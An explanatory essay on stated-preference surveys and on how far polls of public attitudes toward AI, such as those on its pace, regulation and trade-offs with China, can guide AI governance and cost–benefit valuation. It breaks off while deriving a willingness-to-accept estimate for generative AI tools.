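# How far surveys of public attitudes should guide AI governance

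## What stated-preference surveys are and what governments use them for

A stated-preference survey asks people what they want, what they would choose or what they would pay. This definition covers both opinion polls on whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and surveys that ask households whether they would vote for a tax to protect a coastline. Economists mostly reserve the term for the second kind. Politicians and campaigners cite survey answers as evidence of public support. Government economists use them to put a money value on things that nobody sells, and companies and officials use them to forecast what people will do. A survey that is good for one of these purposes may be bad for another.

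### The basic terms

Suppose a town is considering turning a derelict lot into a park. A resident who tells an interviewer that the town should build it, or that she would give $30 a year towards it, has expressed a stated preference. Her revealed preference is what her actual purchases, use or other binding choices imply she wants. The evidence includes whether she goes to parks, what she spends to get there, and whether she paid extra for a house near one. Economists can use such evidence to estimate what a park is worth in money. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public proposals, describes two ways of doing so. Analysts compare house prices in areas with more and less green space, or they add up the time and money visitors spend reaching a site with free admission.

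Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something; for this resident and this park, it is $30 a year. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for losing something. If the park already existed and a developer wanted the land, the same resident might refuse anything under $100 a year. Both answers can be sincere, because her income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand, and the compensation question treats the park as already hers.

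Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. If residents say they would pay $30 on average but actually pay $15, the bias is $15. Researchers usually express it as a ratio, mean hypothetical willingness to pay divided by mean real willingness to pay, which is 2 in this example. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

Many economists once dismissed stated-preference surveys. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this view with a line from 1965: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." In 1979 Bishop and Heberlein tested this by offering hunters real cash for their goose-hunting permits. Judged by the cash offers, the prices at which hunters had said they would sell were about 60% too high. Yet the survey's estimate of willingness to pay (WTP)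 was close to one based on the hunters' travel costs, and many readers took the study as support for the method.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest stated-preference survey is the agree/disagree poll, which records how far each person agrees with a statement such as "the town needs a new park". AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) put six statements about AI regulation to 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents wanted governments to decide when AI is safe or unsafe, and they wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems. In this format, people can agree with both ideas without saying which should take priority if they conflict.

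In a forced choice, people pick one option from a short list, such as a park or repaired pavements. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a US polling organisation, in which adults chose whether AI was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. The pollsters also asked how important various aims should be to the government, and respondents could rate all of them as important. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation as extremely or very important.

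A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between options whose features, often including cost, vary at random. Political scientists call it a conjoint experiment. Residents might choose between a park with a playground that costs them $40 in tax and one without a playground that costs $20, and then choose between another pair. The random variation lets researchers work out how much each feature contributes to the choice.

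Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave 14,239 people in seven countries a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then showed them pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms did the regulating, and whether regulation was national or international. A proposal that aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that aimed at innovation. Since proposals are chosen half the time on average, that is roughly 56% against 44%, a clear but far from unanimous preference. The other two features affected choices about a quarter as much. Respondents also rated each proposal on a seven-point scale, and even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint.

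A choice experiment can also estimate WTP if cost is one of the features. Suppose a playground raises a park's appeal by β, and each extra dollar of tax lowers it by γ. WTP for the playground is then β/γ. For example, if the playground makes up for exactly $15 of extra tax, WTP is $15. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not include a cost, so their 12 points cannot be converted into dollars.

Contingent valuation takes the park as a whole. Researchers describe it, name a cost and ask whether the respondent would pay, or vote to pay, that amount. Each person sees an amount drawn at random, and the pattern of yes votes gives the average. Suppose that 70% of residents vote yes at $10, 40% at $30 and 15% at $60. Then 15% value the park at $60 or more, another 25% at somewhere between $30 and $60, and another 30% at between $10 and $30. Placing everyone at the bottom of their band gives

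0.15 × $60 + 0.25 × $30 + 0.30 × $10 = $19.50

per resident, which is a cautious estimate of mean WTP.

### Valuing what nobody sells

Governments need such figures because a cost–benefit analysis compares costs and benefits in money, and many of the things that public policy provides have no price. The UK Treasury tells officials to start from market prices. It says stated preference may be unreliable because answers are often biased or inconsistent, and allows it only where robust revealed-preference data are missing, which is often the case. The UK health department uses surveys to value a quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. The government study *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage* examined what the Natural History Museum is worth to people who do not visit it.

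Economists call that last quantity non-use value, and it is why surveys are still used despite the criticism. Someone who is glad that a museum or a species exists but never goes near it makes no purchase or journey that an analyst could study. Johnston and colleagues describe stated preference as the only available way to estimate such values, and also to value changes outside the range of current markets or observed conditions. Much of what an AI safety rule might provide is in the second category, since there is no record of people paying to avoid a kind of accident that has not yet happened.

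In the United States, the method developed largely in response to oil spills. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that compensation for environmental damage could include the value people place on a resource's mere existence, which only surveys can measure. The Exxon Valdez tanker ran aground in Alaska the same year. Exxon's consultants later compiled evidence that contingent valuation could not measure non-use value reliably. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency leading the damage assessment, responded by convening an expert panel, whose 1993 guidelines shaped the field. By 2011 researchers had produced at least 7,500 stated-preference studies, and the results now appear in policy analysis, lawsuits, business decisions and advocacy.

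After the 2010 BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico, NOAA commissioned 18 researchers to value the damage, according to Virginia Tech (2017). According to UC San Diego's *Economists price BP oil spill damage to natural resources at $17.2 billion*, the researchers described a programme that would prevent a similar spill and asked people to vote for or against it at a randomly assigned tax. The average household would pay a one-time tax of $153 to prevent the larger of two sets of injuries, which included harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and young sea turtles as well as oiled marshes and dead birds. Multiplying $153 by the number of households gave the $17.2 billion. That implies about 112 million households, so each dollar in the average answer adds about $112 million to the total.

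For regulation in general, US agencies follow Circular A-4, a manual from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The office issued a new version in 2023, then rescinded it in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. Anyone who cites the 2023 version to justify a dollar figure for an AI rule is relying on withdrawn guidance.

### Opinion on AI in autumn 2026

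By autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast and wanted more rules for it. Between 24 and 28 September, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, a probability sample drawn at random from a list covering the population. Labow reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found that 66% wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. The share who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress had risen from 7% in December to 21%, though 61% named inflation and the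 cost of living.

Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey found that average agreement that AI requires regulation was well above neutral in all seven countries surveyed. It was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India. The countries differed more over what regulation should look like. British, German and American respondents had the strongest preference for safety over innovation, while in China the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Respondents in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

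### One question, three uses

Majorities like these are better evidence for some claims than for others. If 80% of residents agree that the town needs a park, the council has fair evidence of public support. The result doesn't measure how much residents value the park, because someone who would pay $1 and someone who would pay $500 each count as one yes. It also doesn't predict how many people will visit, since people may like the idea of a park but not go.

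Other surveys may also suit one use but not another. A survey of local dog owners might predict weekday use very well, but the council would learn almost nothing from it about what taxpayers want. If every resident states double what they would really pay, the money figure will be twice what it should be, but the answers may still correctly rank the park above a car park.

Suppose three-quarters of adults tell a pollster that advanced AI should need a safety test before release, and a minister wants to cite this as public support for a bill. The minister needs a representative sample, wording that does not push people towards yes, and a question close enough to the actual bill. The last requirement is easy to underrate. AlgoSoc's respondents wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, which is close to supporting a test but leaves out who would run it and what would happen to a system that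 failed. People who agree on the principle can disagree about such details. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of those listed. Support for a test is therefore weak evidence of support for a test run by a particular agency or company.

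A finance ministry would need to ask a different question to use the survey as a measure of value. Researchers would have to specify which systems the test covers, which harms it makes less likely and by how much, and how the household would pay, perhaps through a tax or a more expensive subscription. They would then vary the amount at random, as the BP team did. Suppose the average came to $20 a household, or about $2.2 billion across the 112 million households in the BP calculation. If people would really pay only half of what they say, the benefit would fall to $1.1 billion, and a testing programme that costs $1.5 billion would no longer be worth its cost. The same error would do much less to weaken the claim that most people want testing.

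A forecast has to specify which behaviour it predicts. An AI company may want to know whether customers will pay extra for a tested system or drop an untested one, and a party strategist may want to know whether anyone will change their vote over the issue. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the polling literature, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. The vast majority of the AI survey questions they catalogued are about what people think. The attitude–behaviour gap is researchers' term for the difference between the attitudes or intentions people report and what they later do. Navigator Research's figures give a reason to expect such a gap with AI, since 62% of frequent AI users want more regulation, almost the same share as in the public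 at large. Wanting rules for AI evidently does not stop people from using it. To forecast sales, the company would do better to ask about a specific purchase at a specific price, and then check what the same people bought.

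## Checking what an AI opinion poll measured

A poll's headline figure rarely comes with the question's wording, the answer options, who responded, any downside the question mentioned, or how much respondents cared. Some of these can move the figure by 20 points or more. Pollsters usually publish the details in a statement of method and a topline, which lists each question with the share of respondents who gave each answer. If a campaign or company cites a poll but publishes neither, nobody can check what the poll measured, and the figure should count for little.

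### Wording

Several pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens for *The Economist* between 9 and 11 May, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", and 71% chose "It's moving too fast". Three weeks later, again for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and 65% answered "too quickly". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. The share was 64% in the September AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC run together.

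| Poll | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Pew Research Center, February | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Only about half of the 1,502 registered voters in another September poll said AI was moving too fast, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* for the news site Semafor. The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had targeted during his failed run for Congress. The result was 14 points below AP-NORC's figure, a gap that chance cannot explain, since samples of this size are usually accurate to within about three points. The sponsor's interest is also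 an unlikely explanation, because a group founded by a critic of the industry had no reason to want a low number. That leaves the wording, the answer options or the difference between registered voters and all adults. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, quotes Bores as saying of AI politics that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs", which is also a fair description of AI polling.

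None of these questions asked what anyone should do. YouGov's 71% find the pace of AI too fast, but some of them may want schools and employers to catch up rather than AI to slow down, and others may simply feel uneasy. Other pollsters have asked directly about slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. The two answers are compatible if people use them to express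 caution, but they are less useful to a legislator who has to choose one of the two policies for a bill.

The wording can also steer people. *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters on the Human Statement website, asked respondents to choose between pairs of long statements. One statement was that AI must stay under human control, that people should be able to stop it, and that its builders should be honest about what it can do. The opposing one was that AI should run with more independence "because speed and scale matter". Respondents preferred the first by 77% to 11%. But few people would oppose honesty, and a respondent who wanted honest builders but had no view on whether people should be able to stop AI could only express that by choosing the whole package. The result is decent evidence that the package is popular, but poor evidence about any single item in it.

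Two large polls in 2025 seemed to contradict each other. The polling company Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, 42% to 41%, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. To find out why the results differed, Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, put the Ipsos statement, "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", to 500 adults on 30 October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had thought about their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, and 62% of this group agreed with the statement while 10% disagreed. Among the roughly 36% of the sample who had considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

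Second Raven concludes that Ipsos's question leads people to think about products they use, while Pew's leads them to think about something larger. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Second Raven did not rerun Pew's question, and its own result on the Ipsos statement was 50% to 20%, far from the near-tie it set out to explain. Respondents also chose what to think about, so people who already disliked AI may have thought of job losses for that reason, or offered job losses afterwards to explain their dislike. A better test would ask a random half of the sample about AI in their own lives and the other half about AI in society.

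YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June comes closer to that, because the same people answered both kinds of question. 37% expected AI to affect them personally in a positive way, and 35% in a negative way. For the US economy, 17% expected mostly or entirely positive effects and 41% mostly or entirely negative ones. So Second Raven's distinction seems real. A company that cites the personal figures and a campaigner who cites the economic ones may both be reporting public opinion accurately.

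Pew's answer options add to the contrast. Its respondents could also say they were equally concerned and excited, and 38% did. Ipsos's agree-or-disagree format has no obvious answer for people with such mixed feelings, and some of them probably agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

### Answer options and non-attitudes

The table of polls on AI's pace shows how a "don't know" option changes the results. YouGov's early May poll did not offer one, but its poll three weeks later did. The share who said "too fast" fell by six points, and "about right" fell by five. YouGov also changed the wording, so the comparison does not isolate the option's effect, but the option seems to have mattered more. Among people with an opinion, 74% said "too quickly" in the later poll (65 out of 88), against 71% in the earlier one. The same calculation for Pew gives 75%. The three polls therefore agree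 closely about people who have a view, and their results differ mainly because of how they handled people who were unsure.

The AP-NORC poll fits less well. Its three answers add up to 99%, so there are almost no unsure people to leave out, but 8% of its respondents said "too slow", at least four times the share in the other polls. Labow's account refers to the pace of AI technology in the United States, which may have made some respondents think of competition with China. This explanation is a guess, but the difference is a reason not to treat the four polls as interchangeable.

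Most people without an opinion will pick an answer if they have to. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude, a term coined by Philip Converse. In 1964 Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on these questions and answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability among people with settled views. The dispute has never been fully settled, but on either account a person's answer to a single question is weak evidence of what they think.

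Other researchers tested the idea by asking about laws that did not exist. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and in 1980 reported that about a third had offered an opinion. When the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion, a tenth or fewer gave one. In 1995 the *Washington Post* asked a national sample whether Congress should repeal the same imaginary act, and roughly four in ten took a side. More did so when the question attributed the idea to President Clinton or to the Republicans in Congress. These people used the information in the question, a vague title and sometimes a politician they liked or disliked, rather than just guessing.

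Polls on AI bills can prompt people to give opinions on bills they hadn't heard of. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes a question about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a real bill that would protect employees of AI companies who report safety problems. The question described the bill, named its Republican and Democratic sponsors and gave an argument on each side. Respondents supported the bill by 69% to 14%, but few of them can have known about it before. The result is useful because it shows how people react to a fair summary of the bill, but it doesn't show that they had a view on it already, and an advertising campaign could change their reaction.

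Views on AI in general seem more stable. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March and again in June or July. It then calculated the correlation between their first and second answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that everyone kept the same relative position. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States and 0.55 for support for local data centres. It was 0.66 for how often people used AI, a factual question, so opinions about AI's impact were almost as stable as people's reports of their own habits. Some of the instability must be real change, since opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. The figure for AI's impact excludes about 12% of the panel, presumably because they were unsure in at least one interview, so it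 describes the people most likely to have a view.

The public is less sure on more detailed questions. In the spring survey, only 1% of respondents did not know whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33% did not know whether federal or state governments should take the lead. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 42% were unsure. The gap between the two questions may partly come from how visibly the survey offered "not sure" with each one. Still, it fits the pattern in Converse's work that people have a general feeling about a subject long before they have a view on which institution should deal with it. A minister can use these results to argue that the public wants more regulation, but has little basis for claiming a public mandate for a federal regulator over state ones.

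### Who answered

A probability sample is drawn at random so that every adult has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC uses AmeriSpeak, a panel that NORC recruits this way, and interviews people online and by phone. AP-NORC (2026) then weights the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches census figures and the result of the 2024 election. For its December 2025 survey on AI, Fox News instead drew a random sample of 1,001 registered voters from a national voter file, reaching 746 by phone and 255 through a text message with a link.

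An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for small payments. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in it, so the pollster relies on weighting to correct the sample's makeup. In *AI Usage* (2026), a typical survey, YouGov picked 1,082 people from its panel and weighted them by age, sex, race, education, region, past votes, party and voter registration. The weights ran from 0.052 to 6.076, so one respondent's answer counted over a hundred times as much as another's. Weighting works well if the people of a given age, education and party who join panels think like those who don't. This assumption is worrying for polls about AI, because people who choose to fill in online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than those who don't. The margin of error that pollsters publish with such results covers only chance, and an unrepresentative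 sample can be wrong by much more.

A reader can sometimes check the mix against other surveys. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit funded by philanthropists but not companies, surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 40% were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both. That is almost the reverse of Pew's result, and it also differs from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found more concern than excitement in March.

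Nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with 39% in YouGov's April survey. Too many frequent users would push the results towards excitement, but that can't fully explain them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, even heavy users were more likely to expect a negative impact on the country (34%) than a positive one (23%). The order of the questions might also have contributed. Fathom had people rate 20 principles for a "good future with AI", and if they reported their feelings afterwards, they had just spent several minutes imagining things going well. Fathom's percentages are an unreliable measure of how the country feels about AI. Comparisons between its questions are more reliable, because the same people answered them.

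Some people in opt-in panels answer carelessly or lie about who they are to earn the payment. In 2020 the Pew Research Center estimated that these bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of several opt-in samples and about 1% of samples recruited by post from address lists. Many of them answered yes to almost anything. In another Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

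How much this matters depends on the size of the true figure. Suppose 5% of a sample is bogus and always agrees. If 70% of real people support a safety test, the poll will show

0.95 × 70% + 5% = 71.5%,

which hardly changes anything. If only 3% of real people hold some extreme view, the poll will show nearly 8%, and a journalist may write that the view has more than doubled its following. Bogus respondents are therefore a minor problem for claims about large majorities and a serious one for claims about small or young groups.

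AI models have made the problem worse. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that used a language model to answer online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters insert to catch people who aren't reading. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. The AI Policy Institute, like many others that use web panels, gives less weight to people who fail attention checks, which reduces the influence of careless respondents but probably not of programs like Westwood's. Panels that recruit by post are harder for a program to enter because they invite people from a list of home addresses, although a real member could still ask a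 chatbot to do the survey.

Some researchers and companies openly use AI-generated answers as a cheap replacement for respondents. James Bisbee and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking ChatGPT to answer as thousands of different Americans would. The average answers were close to those of a real survey. But they varied less from person to person than real people's answers do, and they changed when the team slightly reworded the instructions or repeated the exercise some months later. A poll of AI-generated answers is a prediction of what people would say, so it should not count as evidence that anyone said it.

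### Adding a cost or an alternative

Most questions about AI rules ask people whether they want a benefit. Fathom also asked about what they would have to give up. Support for international cooperation on AI was 47%, but it fell by more than a quarter, to 34%, when the question made clear that the United States would have to give up some control. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes a similar result for children's safety. Ninety percent of respondents thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them, but the public was split when the alternative was to release products faster and monitor them afterwards. A politician who promised verification because of the 90% figure would meet opposition that the first question didn't measure.

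The other way to make a question harder is to change the alternative to the policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that the institute designed itself, conducted on 10 and 11 June with 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel. The survey compared the same policies with different alternatives.

| Policy | Alternative | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative |
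|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No data centres locally | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| No data centres locally | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

The same ban won 63% support against no regulation but only 21% against a different alternative. The 63% is close to the "just under two-thirds" who backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. This suggests that many people endorse a pause because they want something done and a pause is the option the pollster offered. The AI Policy Institute interprets its own result similarly, as opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than support for prohibition. A campaigner who cites the 63% and a company that cites the 21% would both be quoting real answers,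 to questions that differed only in the alternative offered. For local data centres, the polls can also be compared with binding votes.

The objections in the poll were uneven, although the institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection. When it asked about international standards, it warned that they could slow American companies while China carried on without restrictions, and only 55% supported them, with 26% opposed. When it asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, it mentioned no drawback to the standards and said they would help stop AI from producing bioweapons or escaping human control. Unsurprisingly, people preferred the standards by 78% to 8%.

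Opponents of AI regulation most often object that it could help China get ahead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, where Swartz is head of product. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead in AI to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, including when the question mentioned that trade-off. In a March 2025 survey, a majority had also chosen stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, though a majority also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress. People plainly care about the competition but put it second when they have to choose. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too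 fast*, report similar AP-NORC results, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so of competing with China.

Fathom's and Change Research's results concern different losses, so they can differ without being inconsistent. Americans in these surveys accept some risk of losing the lead to China but are much less willing to hand decisions to other countries. The word "potentially" also makes losing the lead easier to accept. None of these questions involved respondents giving up anything of their own, such as money or a service they use every day. Surveys that put a price on a policy do involve this, and they need separate checks.

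### How a choice experiment isolates one feature

When a pollster rewrites a question to add a drawback, several things usually change at once. A choice experiment avoids this by varying each feature separately and at random. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals had three features (aim, regulator and level) with two versions each, which gives eight possible proposals. Because the features are combined at random, safety proposals are as likely as innovation proposals to be international or government-run. If people choose the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

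The experiment's result of roughly 56% to 44% in favour of safety makes the preference look weaker than it is. If each proposal draws its features independently, half of all pairs have the same aim on both sides, and in those pairs the aim can't affect the choice. Let *p* be the share who pick the safety proposal when the aims do differ. Then

½ × 50% + ½ × *p* = 56%,

so *p* is 62%. The same calculation for the other features, where the gaps were about 3 points, gives about 53%, barely more than a coin toss. So people chose safety over innovation by roughly 62 to 38 when other things were equal. That is a clear preference, but it is far less lopsided than the 69% to 19% by which the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on opportunity. The samples differ, and the institute's question also listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among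 the risks that a review would look for.

Lundgren and Tallberg had respondents judge proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. The preference for safety was about the same in all three, but the choice of regulator varied more. Respondents favoured governments for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government regulation, Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting companies regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans showed no significant preference. Someone who cites the study for the claim that "the world wants governments to regulate AI" is relying on an average across seven countries, only four of which preferred government regulation.

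Political ideology made no difference to these preferences, but seeing AI as risky did. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less emphasis on safety than others. People who knew more about AI were more likely to think it needs regulation, which is evidence that support for rules does not come mainly from people who know nothing about the subject.

Dynata, a commercial panel company, supplied the poll's respondents and matched them to each country by age, sex and education. This matching cannot make online panellists in India or South Africa resemble people who are rarely online. The averages also mix how many people want something with how much they want it. Suppose 40% of respondents care only about safety and always choose it, while 60% lean towards innovation but let it decide only when nothing else differs. Respondents will choose safety proposals more often, even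 though most of them would rather have innovation. Scott Abramson and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can happen in choice experiments on political candidates, and it could also occur in polls about AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg presented "innovation" as an aim but did not tell respondents what they would lose without it. Sönke Ehret came closer to testing such a loss in a 2022 experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. Ehret varied the economic consequences and ethical features of AI systems and examined when people wanted governments to restrict or prohibit the systems. Both mattered a good deal, and the balance between them differed considerably by country. People evidently trade ethical concerns against economic ones when a survey shows them both. A poll that mentions only the risks will therefore overstate how much regulation they would accept.

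### When many wordings agree

Pollsters can answer much of this criticism by showing that the same side wins under different wordings, which we wouldn't expect if opinions on AI regulation were mere reactions to wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, five as choices between two approaches and three as proposals to support or oppose. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, so quoting only the 78% is selective, but oversight won every time by at least five to two.

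One organisation's eight questions to one sample are not eight independent tests, because the question writers may share a bias and respondents like to be consistent. The stronger evidence is that pollsters with different methods and sponsors get similar results. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability sample, 68% said in the summer that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Navigator Research's figures for more and less regulation are very close to these. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's results from seven countries are consistent with these findings.

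Opinion is also steady over time when the wording stays the same. In each of the last four summers, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share more concerned than excited was 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%, and the share more excited stayed between 9% and 11%. Random answers would not favor the same side so heavily every year. Opinion can still shift within groups while the totals stay steady. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

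The same test shows which claims are fragile. A ban on more powerful AI is more popular than some alternatives and less popular than others. Support for international cooperation changes when the question mentions American control. People have weak opinions on which level of government should lead. Polls find public support for regulating AI with nearly every wording tried, but claims of support for a particular regulation usually rely on one question from one sponsor.

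Respondents will also reject a statement about AI risk if they think it goes too far. When YouGov asked whether everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and 28% were unsure. So the large majorities for regulation cannot come only from people who agree with every alarming statement about AI.

### Intensity

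A majority can sincerely support a policy but care very little about it, so some polls ask how strongly people agree. In *AI Principles*, 69% strongly agreed that humans must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly. Only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, and 24% were unsure. A summary that combined "strongly" and "somewhat" would report 83% and 69% agreement, and hide how many people agreed only somewhat.

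People can strongly agree with any number of things, however, while ranking requires them to choose. In the poll that Gold reports, registered voters placed AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. That same month, eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Both answers can be sincere, since people who think AI matters a great deal may still think that prices, health care and crime matter more.

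Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found the same thing outside the United States. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, including the Seismic Foundation, so they would not have hoped for this low ranking. They then tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every group.

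The ranking may understate concern about what AI does, because a voter who fears losing a job to AI will probably name jobs as the issue, and a pollster who lists "AI" and "jobs" separately will count that voter under jobs. Attention to AI is also growing. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues tripled in ten months, and 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become more important politically.

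For now, majority opinion on AI has less political influence because the issue is a low priority for the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and interest groups largely decide the outcome, whatever most people would prefer. Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

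## Checking a money figure from a willingness-to-pay survey

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude are worth $172 billion a year to the Americans who use them. A company could cite that figure to oppose almost any AI rule. The figure is based on one yes-or-no question, which the researchers asked 1,908 users in March 2026, and some of the steps between the question and the total matter far more than others.

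### From one question to $172 billion

The researchers asked respondents whether they would give up AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The question was about being paid to give up tools that respondents already had, so the answers measure willingness to accept (WTA).

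A "no" at $50 shows only that this person's WTA is above $50. To get from such answers to an average, the researchers fitted a curve called a logit, which gives the probability that a user accepts an offer of *p* dollars:

Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln *p*), where Λ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here α sets how many people accept $1, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, an increase from $10 to $20 has the same effect on the odds of acceptance as an increase from $100 to $200.

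The median is the offer that half of users would accept. Setting the probability to one half gives

median WTA = exp(−α/β),

which came to $11.48. The mean is the area under the curve of users who would keep their tools at each price:

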